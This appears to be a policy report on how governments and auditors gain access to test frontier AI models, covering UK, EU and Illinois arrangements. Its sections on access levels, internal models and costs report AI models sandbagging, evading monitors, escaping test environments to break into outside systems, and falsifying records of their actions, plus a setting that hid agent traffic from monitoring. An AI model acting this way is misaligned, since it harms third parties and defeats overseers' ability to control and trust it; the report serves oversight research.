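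Wider agreements have not gone further. In September, 22 political leaders called for common AI standards and trusted testing capacity in every region, but the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). In November, six countries and ten companies signed a declaration agreeing to develop common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States and China did not sign and that it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

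One obstacle to using a foreign institute's results is that most of the institutes are not regulators, so their governments make few formal decisions that those results could replace. Another is a lack of trust. NIST says the American centre takes part in the network partly to promote methods that "reflect American values", which may make other governments wary of relying on its judgement.

A sound foreign test can also leave out what a regulator needs to know. An Indian regulator would not have learned from a test in English that an agent would help with a scam in Telugu. Regulators could begin by accepting foreign results for abilities that vary little between countries, such as finding software flaws, while testing safeguards in their own languages themselves.

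## What outside testers are allowed to see

A regulator can use a foreign institute's results only if the institute was allowed to test the model. AISI is the best-funded government tester in the world, according to Bloomberg, but for six weeks in the autumn of 2026 it could not count on access to the newest American models before their release.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners without first letting AISI test it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the Financial Times' report that comparable American organisations did get the model, and that no company had previously withheld a major model from the institute. Outsiders can't easily check the last point. In January, in reply to a parliamentary question about which companies had given AISI their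 latest models, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the government gives no "running commentary" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

Anthropic had been more open earlier in the year. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been able to examine Mythos and Fable before their launch, which few others could do (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic did not explain the change. Its launch announcement said only that Mythos 5.1 was available to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026).

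On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day, in a story carried by Business Standard. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the stated reason was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior official added that these were American companies and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model.

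That last claim fits awkwardly with AISI's testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which took place before the model's public release and at about the time Anthropic was launching Mythos 5.1. Perhaps American agencies had already finished with Astra, since the request concerned who tested first and did not rule out British tests. But a US review can take up to 30 days under the June executive order, and if a company launches as soon as the review ends, AISI would have no chance to test the model before release.

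*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched on 22 September. Neither company would comment, so it is unclear how far they complied.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) notes that the White House and both companies did not immediately respond to questions. Narayan confirmed the news in a speech the following day. In November AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra shortly before OpenAI released it, so access to at least one company's models had resumed.

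### Access that rests on goodwill

AISI still had plenty to test in September. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it continued to see some of the world's most capable models before release, and it could always test models on public sale or with open weights. Being shut out of Mythos 5.1 mattered more than being shut out of most models would have, because only American organisations could use it, whereas testers can buy access to an ordinary product after launch. The European Union's cybersecurity agency did not have Mythos 5.1 either, though it had begun testing the older Mythos 5 on 10 September after months of talks.

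Voluntary access worked well for AISI for most of its existence. It assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). De Zoete credits "trusted relationships" with the companies, but those relationships could not protect its access when the companies' own government intervened. As far as anyone outside knows, Anthropic broke no agreement by withholding Mythos 5.1 and owed nobody an explanation. A minister's lobbying restored access. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the restored access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

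Commentators drew different lessons. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought it "unserious" for Britain to build an AI strategy on AISI beyond the next two years, because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The October reversal is weak evidence against McBride's prediction. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, was more concerned about safety than about Britain, and pointed out that AISI has more overall capacity than the US centre. Dangerous abilities are more likely to go unnoticed everywhere if the better-equipped tester lacks access.

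The American restrictions on Mythos in June had already served as a warning to other institutes. At a later meeting in Seoul, delegates asked for earlier notice from the US government of any similar action, according to Yoo (2026), in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*.

The same week the Mythos 5.1 story broke, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI (Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026)). The word "access" can therefore refer both to what a company is withholding and to something much broader that it is granting at the same time.

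### From prompts to live systems

Specialists usually describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) define black-box access as sending prompts and reading outputs, grey-box access as a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access as a full view with the freedom to retrain the model. Hurel and colleagues also count training data and development documents as part of white-box access. A company's promise of "white-box access" may therefore mean different things, and an agreement that lists each item would be safer. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outsiders get black-box access at the developer's discretion, and deeper access is rare.

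A tester who can only query the finished product can prove that its safeguards fail by getting one usable recipe for a weapon. A refusal proves much less, because the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the information or its safeguards blocked it, and a different prompt might have worked. Limits on how many prompts a customer can send may also keep the sample too small for a reliable result.

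Testing a model without its safeguards lets testers measure what it can do separately from what it is willing to do. The developer either switches off the filters or supplies a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse requests. AISI ran its Zero Energy tests with the safeguards against hacking switched off. The results show that the Astra models can break into such a network, but not how easily a member of the public could get them to do it. Poor results at this level are still ambiguous, because the tester may have used weak prompts or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which specialists call sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra, when prompted to sandbag, could evade even monitors designed to catch it.

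Access to the model's written reasoning helps with this problem, because a model sometimes writes that it is refusing or that it thinks it is in a test. METR found that automated monitors caught an average of 80% of bad behaviour when they could read the reasoning and 52% when they couldn't. But harmless-looking reasoning is weak evidence of harmless intentions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at doing tasks without written reasoning and at controlling what it writes. It also describes a technical error at Anthropic that made rewards depend partly on the reasoning text in 8% of training episodes. Such rewards can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to the grader.

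Beneath the text are numerical signals. Before each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A tester who can see these probabilities can measure behaviour too rare to observe directly. Suppose that a dangerous reply begins with a particular sequence of ten tokens, and the model gives each a probability of 30% once the earlier ones are in place. The probability of the whole sequence is

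0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000059, or about 1 in 170,000

A black-box tester, who sees only the model's outputs, would need about 507,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing this dangerous opening once. A tester who can see the model's probabilities can calculate how likely that opening is in a single pass through the model. This method can miss dangerous content, because the same content could begin in countless other ways and the tester has to think of each one. If the model reasons before it answers, the calculated probability applies only to one particular chain of reasoning.

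Testers can also examine activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it works. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues cite research in which attacks on these internal states exposed dangerous abilities that prompting had not revealed. Some researchers look for activation patterns that accompany lying. A detector based on these patterns can flag behavior for a closer look, but it is trained on known examples of lies and may miss new kinds of deception that don't resemble them.

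In retraining, or fine-tuning, the tester trains the model on extra examples, such as hacking tasks with solutions, to bring out abilities that prompting leaves hidden. If a model still fails after serious retraining, that is much stronger evidence that it lacks the ability than a failure to answer prompts. Retraining matters most for open-weight models and those that customers can retrain, since an attacker could do the same. A retrained model's success needs more careful interpretation, because the tester may have taught the model something it didn't know.

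Holding a model's weights gives a tester more independence from the developer, more than it gives new methods. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note that a developer can offer many grey-box and white-box tools through a remote connection while keeping the weights on its own servers. But a tester with its own copy, as the US centre had of GLM-5.2, can keep its questions secret and repeat a test after the developer has replaced or withdrawn the model. A tester can't learn from the weights alone what filters surround a commercial product or how the company uses the model internally.

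Answering those questions requires access to the company's documents, staff and live systems. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. Changing one setting disguised an agent's traffic and made it much less likely to be monitored. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The monitoring also missed the work of subagents, which an agent starts to handle parts of a task.

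Accurate documents can still mislead testers who lack live access. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal traffic was exempt from monitoring, but the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on certain hacking tests. In July 2026, models in those tests escaped their sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Even an assessor inside the building sees only the period of the visit. Staff may also censor themselves or move sensitive conversations elsewhere.

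### Models that never leave the company

The Hugging Face break-in involved models inside OpenAI, so a test triggered by a public release would not have prevented it. Other companies had similar failures. Anthropic disclosed that models in its hacking tests had reached the internet through misconfigured systems and got into the systems of three organisations. NPR reported in August that one of Meta's models had compromised another company in a similar way.

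Developers tend to use their most capable models internally first. These models write code, run experiments and help train their successors, often with more autonomy and fewer restrictions than a customer's version would have. Some could access the weights of other models or the software that runs safety tests. A company might also keep a model only for its own use, and an institute whose agreements cover only models due for release would never see it.

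Testing only the final version of a model may also miss behavior that was visible earlier in training. During part of the training of OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. Charnock, Williams and colleagues warn that scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while secretly pursuing another aim, could increase during training and then vanish from the written reasoning. A tester with only the finished model would have no way of knowing this had happened. Testing intermediate versions is relatively easy, because the developer can offer them over the same kind of connection as a finished model, and the tests can run while training continues.

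Outsiders have begun testing internal models. METR has tested some, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered its questionnaire about how they use and monitor AI internally. But a questionnaire depends on honest and well-informed answers, and even a correct answer can omit important information, as OpenAI's monitoring figure did.

### Time, money and changing versions

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found that outside testers typically get days rather than weeks for an evaluation. The table compares some actual arrangements with the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose models, which treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations.

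| Arrangement | Time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AISI and Apollo Research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Less than a week | Too short to design new tests |
| AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy (November 2026) | 4 days | One simulated network |
| METR at Anthropic (March 2026) | 3 weeks | One person, part of one system |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI (July and August 2026) | 6 days on site | No queries to the model involved |
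| EU code of practice | At least 20 working days | A recommended minimum, often not met |

With three weeks or less, testers can usually run tests they already have but can't design new ones, adapt old ones properly or repeat those that went wrong. Long tasks make this worse. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so only three runs fit back to back in a week. A tester can run many copies at once, but if the first batch reveals a fault in the set-up, there may be time for only two more batches that week.

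If testing starts earlier, the developer may still be training the model or adjusting its safeguards, so the tested version can differ from the one released. An early test may miss an ability that appears later, or report a weakness that the company fixes before release. A sensible compromise would be to do most of the testing on an early version and repeat a small, fixed part of it on the final one. A large change in the scores would show that the earlier results no longer apply. The developer would also have to confirm which version it released, and a tester with only remote access would have to take its word for that.

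Costs vary widely. A typical Zero Energy run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, but when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, they had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to review. They spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits on AI help, equal to 4% of the US centre's annual budget. The AI was often unreliable, about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and in around 7% of the transcripts the agents had used methods of falsifying the record of their own actions.

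### Secrets, security and the law

Developers have legitimate reasons to restrict access. An expert can work out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to tokens. Someone who tests several companies' models may unintentionally pass know-how from one company to another. Criminals could use a version without safeguards, or a tester's notes on how to get past the filters.

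Hurel and colleagues sort the security risks into seven categories, including theft of the model, tampering with it, stolen login details and access that persists longer than it should. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from the developers, and Google supported the project. They conclude that poorly understood risks lead developers to restrict access, which holds back useful testing because testers lack the information they need. They reached this conclusion even though such a group might lean towards caution. They recommend standard computer security measures: giving each tester only the access the test requires, and ending it on a fixed date.

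Testers may need vetting too. The hacking benchmark under the June executive order is classified, so a tester without the right American security clearance can't run or check it. Companies may also want to vet anyone who enters their offices. There is a precedent in international nuclear inspections, where a country must agree to each inspector, partly to protect its industrial secrets. But a developer with the same right could reject the testers it expected to be most critical.

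Both testers and developers face legal risk. A researcher who bypasses a chatbot's safeguards without permission has probably broken the company's terms of use, and might lose the account or be sued. Invited assessors face less risk from the company, but others may seek their findings as evidence. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report that a security consultant had written for it. An AI developer may fear that a frank assessment will end up in court in the same way, while a rival that never allowed outside assessments would have no such report to hand over.

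### Protected computing environments

Secure enclaves can resolve some of these conflicts. A secure enclave is a part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't look into. A test inside one works roughly as follows.

1. The developer sends in the model in encrypted form, and the tester does the same with the questions.
2. The hardware produces a signed statement of exactly which software is running.
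3. Both sides check that statement, and only then release the keys that decrypt the model and the questions.
4. The model answers the questions inside the enclave, and only the results that both sides agreed on in advance come out.

Secure evaluation hides the test questions from the developer and the model's weights from the tester. NIST achieves something similar by simpler means in its face recognition tests, where vendors send in compiled programs and NIST keeps the photographs. Frontier models are too valuable, and too demanding to run, for most developers to hand them over this way. The US centre has worked on secure evaluation with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops tools for using data and models without revealing them.

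Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think these tools must become more efficient at large computations and easier to operate before testers can rely on them at scale. Enclaves, for example, still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. A test of hacking ability would be harder to run in an enclave than a list of chemistry questions, because the model needs a simulated network to attack.

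The parties also have to decide what output can leave the enclave. If only a score comes out, nobody can read the transcripts to see whether the model cheated, as frontier models sometimes do. If full transcripts come out, the tester learns more, but someone could steal them and learn the same things. Testing in an enclave also doesn't prove that the public will get the same model. The developer could publish a digital fingerprint of the tested weights, but someone would still have to check that its commercial service was running those weights.

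### Assessors inside the company

In embedded assessment, outside assessors work in the developer's offices with roughly the access of an employee who does similar work. Sensitive material can stay on the company's own machines, which is partly why a developer might prefer this arrangement to sending the material elsewhere. After the two pilots, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting assessors continuously, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised employee-like access, and the heads of Microsoft and xAI expressed general support.

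Charnock, Williams and colleagues want assessors to stay at an AI company permanently and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. They would start with how the company monitors its internal agents, what it prevents those agents from doing, and whether its models behave as intended throughout training. The company could remove sensitive details from a report but not findings that merely embarrass it. Serious problems would go to its board or a similar body and, if that failed, to a government.

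The case for keeping assessors at AI companies permanently is fairly strong, because internal systems change constantly and a visit arranged in advance gives a company time to prepare what the assessors will see. American regulators use the same approach in other industries. At least two federal inspectors work at every nuclear power plant, and bank examiners are continuously present at institutions with more than $500 billion in assets. But those inspectors have legal authority, while AI assessors depend on the company's permission. Amodei described Anthropic's commitment as unilateral, which presumably means that Anthropic could end it.

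Long stays can make assessors sympathetic to the people they work beside. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest having the assessors' colleagues outside the company review the findings, and mention that certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined. They also raise the possibility of an exit clause that lets a developer withdraw before publication, to make participation less frightening. The clause might persuade a company to take part in a first trial, but keeping it permanently would be a mistake, because the public would then see mostly the assessments that went well. NIST deliberately denies that option to face recognition vendors.

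Staffing may be the tightest constraint on embedding assessors in AI companies. Few organisations are qualified to do the work, and an assessor embedded in a company is unavailable for pre-release tests. Embedding also may not help a foreign government's institute. If the White House objects to AISI having remote access to a model, it is unlikely to accept British officials working inside the company that made it.

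### Protection for good-faith testers

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, recommends safe harbours for outside evaluators as a way to learn more than companies choose to disclose. A company can write this protection into a contract, but that helps only the testers it has chosen. A law could also protect a university researcher whom no company invited.

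If testers have legal protection, a criminal caught breaking into a system could claim to be doing research. Sensible conditions would require testers to report the weakness to the developer promptly, take no more data than they need to prove it, and leave other people's systems alone. The last condition matters because even well-meaning testers can put strangers at risk, as happened in AISI's July incident. Protection from legal action by the developer should not cover harm to anyone else.

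A safe harbour is easy to offer and would probably lead more people to look for faults. But it only makes it safer to test systems people can already access, so it would not have helped AISI get Mythos 5.1.

### A legal right of access

Newton-Rex's proposal to make testing mandatory would address the cause of that problem. The European Commission can already demand access to general-purpose models on the European market. An institute with such a power would not have to stay on good terms with a company to see its next model, so it could publish unwelcome findings more freely.

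Requiring access by law also has drawbacks. Under AISI's voluntary arrangements, developers provide access, switch off safeguards, discuss weaknesses and fix them. A company acting under orders might supply exactly what the law lists and dispute the rest. The law would therefore have to specify the version, the safeguards, the level of access, the number of queries and the time allowed. Parliament or Congress would have to update the list as testing methods changed, or let a regulator do so. An institute with a right to sensitive material would also need security good enough to justify that right.

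Britain also has the difficulty that most of the models it wants to test are American. A law covering models on sale in Britain would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which only American organisations could use, or to models that a company keeps for itself. Parliament could instead require any developer doing business in Britain to submit all its frontier models. But the US government showed in June that it can forbid a company to give foreigners access, and if the two countries' laws conflicted, a developer would very likely obey the US government.

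The United States is much better placed to create a right of access, because the leading developers are American. As of early December 2026, its testing centre had no such right. The bill that the House Science Committee approved in June would only order a study of whether the centre should have further powers.

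## Laws that require outside testing, in the European Union and Illinois

The European Commission has a legal right to access AI models and test them, which the American centre lacks, and has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire a private auditor every year. These auditors will mainly check whether a company has done what it promised, rather than test its models.

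### Which models the EU rules cover

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. The main criterion in the European Commission's *Article 51* is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", judged with benchmarks and other technical tools. The Act presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

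A common rule of thumb gives the amount of computation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, the model in the 2024 joint test, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so training it took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek V3.1 is more capable and had a similar amount of training text, but it uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, so its training took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, or a third of the threshold.

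A developer can calculate this number before anyone tests the model, so the threshold is easy to apply. But the number measures the computation used in training, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Article 51 therefore requires the Commission to change the threshold when technical progress makes it outdated.

### What the Commission can demand

Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. This includes deliberately attacking the model to find weaknesses. Article 55 does not mention outside testers. It is unclear which protocols would qualify, because the international network's first detailed guidance covers neither agents nor safeguards.

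If the Commission doubts a developer's answers, it can go through several stages.

1. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information.
2. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate the model, either because that information was insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk.
3. Under Article 93, it can request changes that reduce the risk, or have the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*).
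4. Under Article 101, it can fine the company.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request access to a model through an API (a connection for sending prompts automatically) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. Each request must state the reasons for it, the deadline and the possible fines, and the AI Office must consult a board of member states' representatives before it evaluates a model.

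The European Commission can fine a company just for refusing access. Its *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay €600 million. The Commission must hear the company before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

These powers are much stronger than those of AISI or the American centre, but their extent is uncertain. Article 92 does not specify whether "technical means" include a version of the model without safeguards, its written reasoning or permission to retrain it. A developer could dispute any of these while the deadline passes.

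The power may also come too late for some purposes. The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The European Commission explains that developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so officials may hear of a model early. But officials would probably struggle to demand a test of a model that a company uses only internally.

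### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act. High-risk AI systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, or until 2 August 2028 if they are part of a regulated product, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). One reason for the extension was a shortage of agreed technical methods. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists delayed standards among the factors that made compliance more burdensome than expected.

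The EU did not postpone enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's edition of the Act marks the amendments and shows none in Articles 51, 92 or 101. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written before the amendments passed, had predicted that the delay would not directly affect the Commission's powers over models.

If a company builds an AI system, such as a chatbot, on its own model, the AI Office can also inspect the company's premises and interview people there, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes. Article 92 gives the Office no such powers when it investigates the model alone. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers.

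### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets the expectation that outsiders will test models. The Code is voluntary, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign any of it. Companies that haven't signed must still comply with the Act but can choose another way to do so.

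Signatories must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models with systemic risk, in the words of Appendix 3.5, which Charnock and colleagues quote. This is in addition to the company's own tests. The Code allows two exceptions, which apply separately to each systemic risk:

- The model is at least as safe as an earlier one that has already been through an adequate risk assessment.
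- The company cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 working days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The exception for similar models saves testers from repeating work, but the developer makes the initial comparison and benefits from finding the new model similar. The exception for developers that search for testers and find none is reasonable while so few organisations can do the tests. However, a developer that offers testers too little time or money could help cause the shortage that excuses it.

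To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk and in testing models, adequate security, and an agreement to protect confidential information. The company must give the evaluator enough access, information and time. The Code gives 20 working days for testing only as an example, so a company can allow a different amount of time.

After release, signatories must also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access for research on systemic risks. This access includes the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The same exception for similarly safe models applies. Signatories may not retaliate against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing findings if the evaluators follow rules on responsible disclosure and avoid harm. This is roughly the safe harbour that the California report recommended, but it applies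 only to companies that have signed.

Smaller signatories can ask the AI Office for support or resources to help them meet these commitments. These signatories are small and medium-sized companies, which have fewer than 250 staff, and small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750, subject to limits on turnover or assets. The Code doesn't exempt them from outside testing or guarantee that the Office will pay for it.

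### The AI Office's first months

Before August, the Commission depended on companies to offer it access to their models. OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had not led to access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks of gaining its new powers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date seems likelier, because Mätzler's firm represents AI companies in such dealings and 29 August was a Saturday. The office asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It sent another set of requests to more than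 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

As of early December 2026, the AI Office is not known to have evaluated a model under Article 92. In 2025, without using that power, its staff joined the British and Australian institutes in running hacking tests on two openly released models, which did not require the developers' permission.

Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. Mätzler reports that it has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. In 2025, the Commission also invited bids on contracts worth about €9 million for outside specialists to help it assess risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control.

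Campaigners want the Office to use its powers soon. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind an open letter to the Commission, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years", and that officials should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Four months in, requests for documents are a reasonable start, because under the Act the Office is expected to try them before it evaluates a model for compliance, but it can learn from them only what a company already knows about its model.

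### Illinois Senate Bill 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The House had passed it by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to five, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but the state dropped it after months of negotiations strongly influenced by industry.

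The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its audit requirement on 1 January 2028. A company that first qualifies after that date has 90 days before the requirement applies. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that Illinois enacted the law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Illinois SB 315 |
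|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumption above 10²⁵ operations; others by designation | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Company size | No minimum | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, including affiliates |
| Outside tester | Evaluators chosen by a signatory; the AI Office can also test | Auditor chosen by the developer |
| Subject of the work | The model | The company's compliance and internal controls |
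| Start | Enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Llama 3.1 405B would exceed the European threshold but fall well below the one in Illinois. A start-up that trained a much larger model would also avoid the audit if its revenue was below $500 million, though it would still have to publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents. A $1 million fine is only 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just over the revenue limit, and it is negligible for the largest developers.

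The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An outside auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's section on these frameworks and the related disclosures, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result.

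Auditors get all "reasonably necessary" materials, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect its secrets, the company can require auditors to read these on its premises without taking notes or copies. The law does not expressly give auditors the right to run tests on a model. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Officials also receive the redacted version, so they may not see the details they would need to judge the auditor's work.

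Illinois goes further than the EU on models that never reach the public. Frameworks must cover the risks of a company using its own models internally, and large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks, every three months by default.

### Auditing a company and measuring a model

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add extra safeguards to any model that solves at least half of 100 hacking tasks, with one attempt at each. Its new model solves 45, so the company releases it without them. An auditor checks the records and correctly reports that the company followed its framework. An outside tester then gives the model five attempts at each task and finds that it can solve 70, which shows what the audit did not, that the model is more dangerous than the company thought.

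The law lets each developer define its own thresholds. The developer's framework must also describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the developer can decide how much to promise. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI's current policy is to work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible", and that Anthropic's is to involve them "as appropriate". An auditor would find it hard to show that a developer had broken such a promise. Developers can be penalized for breaking their own frameworks, so those that make precise commitments take a greater risk.

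The EU AI Office faces a similar problem. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers still largely decide what "safe" means, which results are conclusive and when to stop testing. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. That would help outsiders compare companies, but someone would still have to judge whether a company had stopped testing too soon.

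An audit can find problems that no test of a finished model would reveal. OpenAI's monitors were not running on certain hacking tests when its models broke into Hugging Face. An auditor examining the company's internal controls could have asked which activities its monitors did not cover.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors both verify a company's claims and judge its systems against outside standards. It describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out any significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. An audit report should therefore state how much the auditor had to take on trust, and when its conclusions expire, since a change to the model can make them wrong within days.

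### Licensed private verifiers

Illinois requires auditors to be competent but does not license them. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft, would require frontier companies to hire an auditor licensed by the American testing centre but would let them ignore the auditor's recommendations.

A licence would discourage an auditor from approving a careless company just to keep the contract, because the auditor could lose the right to work for anyone else. This would work only if the centre had the staff to notice poor audits and the independence to punish them. Publishing the recommendations would also help, because customers, investors and insurers could then put pressure on a company that ignored them.

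In July 2026, Transformer wrote that Congress might return to the licensing scheme after the November elections. SB 315 already allows for something similar. If Illinois officials designate a federal law with equivalent audits and incident reporting, a developer can comply with that law instead of SB 315.

### Who should do the testing

The best argument for private testers is that governments have too few staff. The AI Office's 36 evaluators could not follow every important model through training, release and later updates. Private firms can hire faster and pay more, and several can work at once. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that using private testers would avoid relying entirely on governments for expertise and speed. Many of its contributors have a stake in the proposal because they work for organisations that could do such audits, including METR and Apollo Research.

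The main objection is that the developer pays the auditor. Illinois removes the most direct incentive for bias by banning payment that depends on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor each year, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. It also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

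The state could assign the auditors and charge the developers. Illinois already plans to divide the cost of administering SB 315 among large developers, so it could collect the auditors' fees the same way. Companies would object to opening their files to someone they had not chosen. The state could answer most of that objection by letting them reject an auditor for a specific conflict of interest, but not for being too strict.

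A public institute relies on its government's support instead of developers' fees. The White House removed the American centre's director after four days and stopped the centre from publishing assessments. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre from the Commerce Department to another department, such as Energy, because Commerce's main task is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with testing for danger (Transformer).

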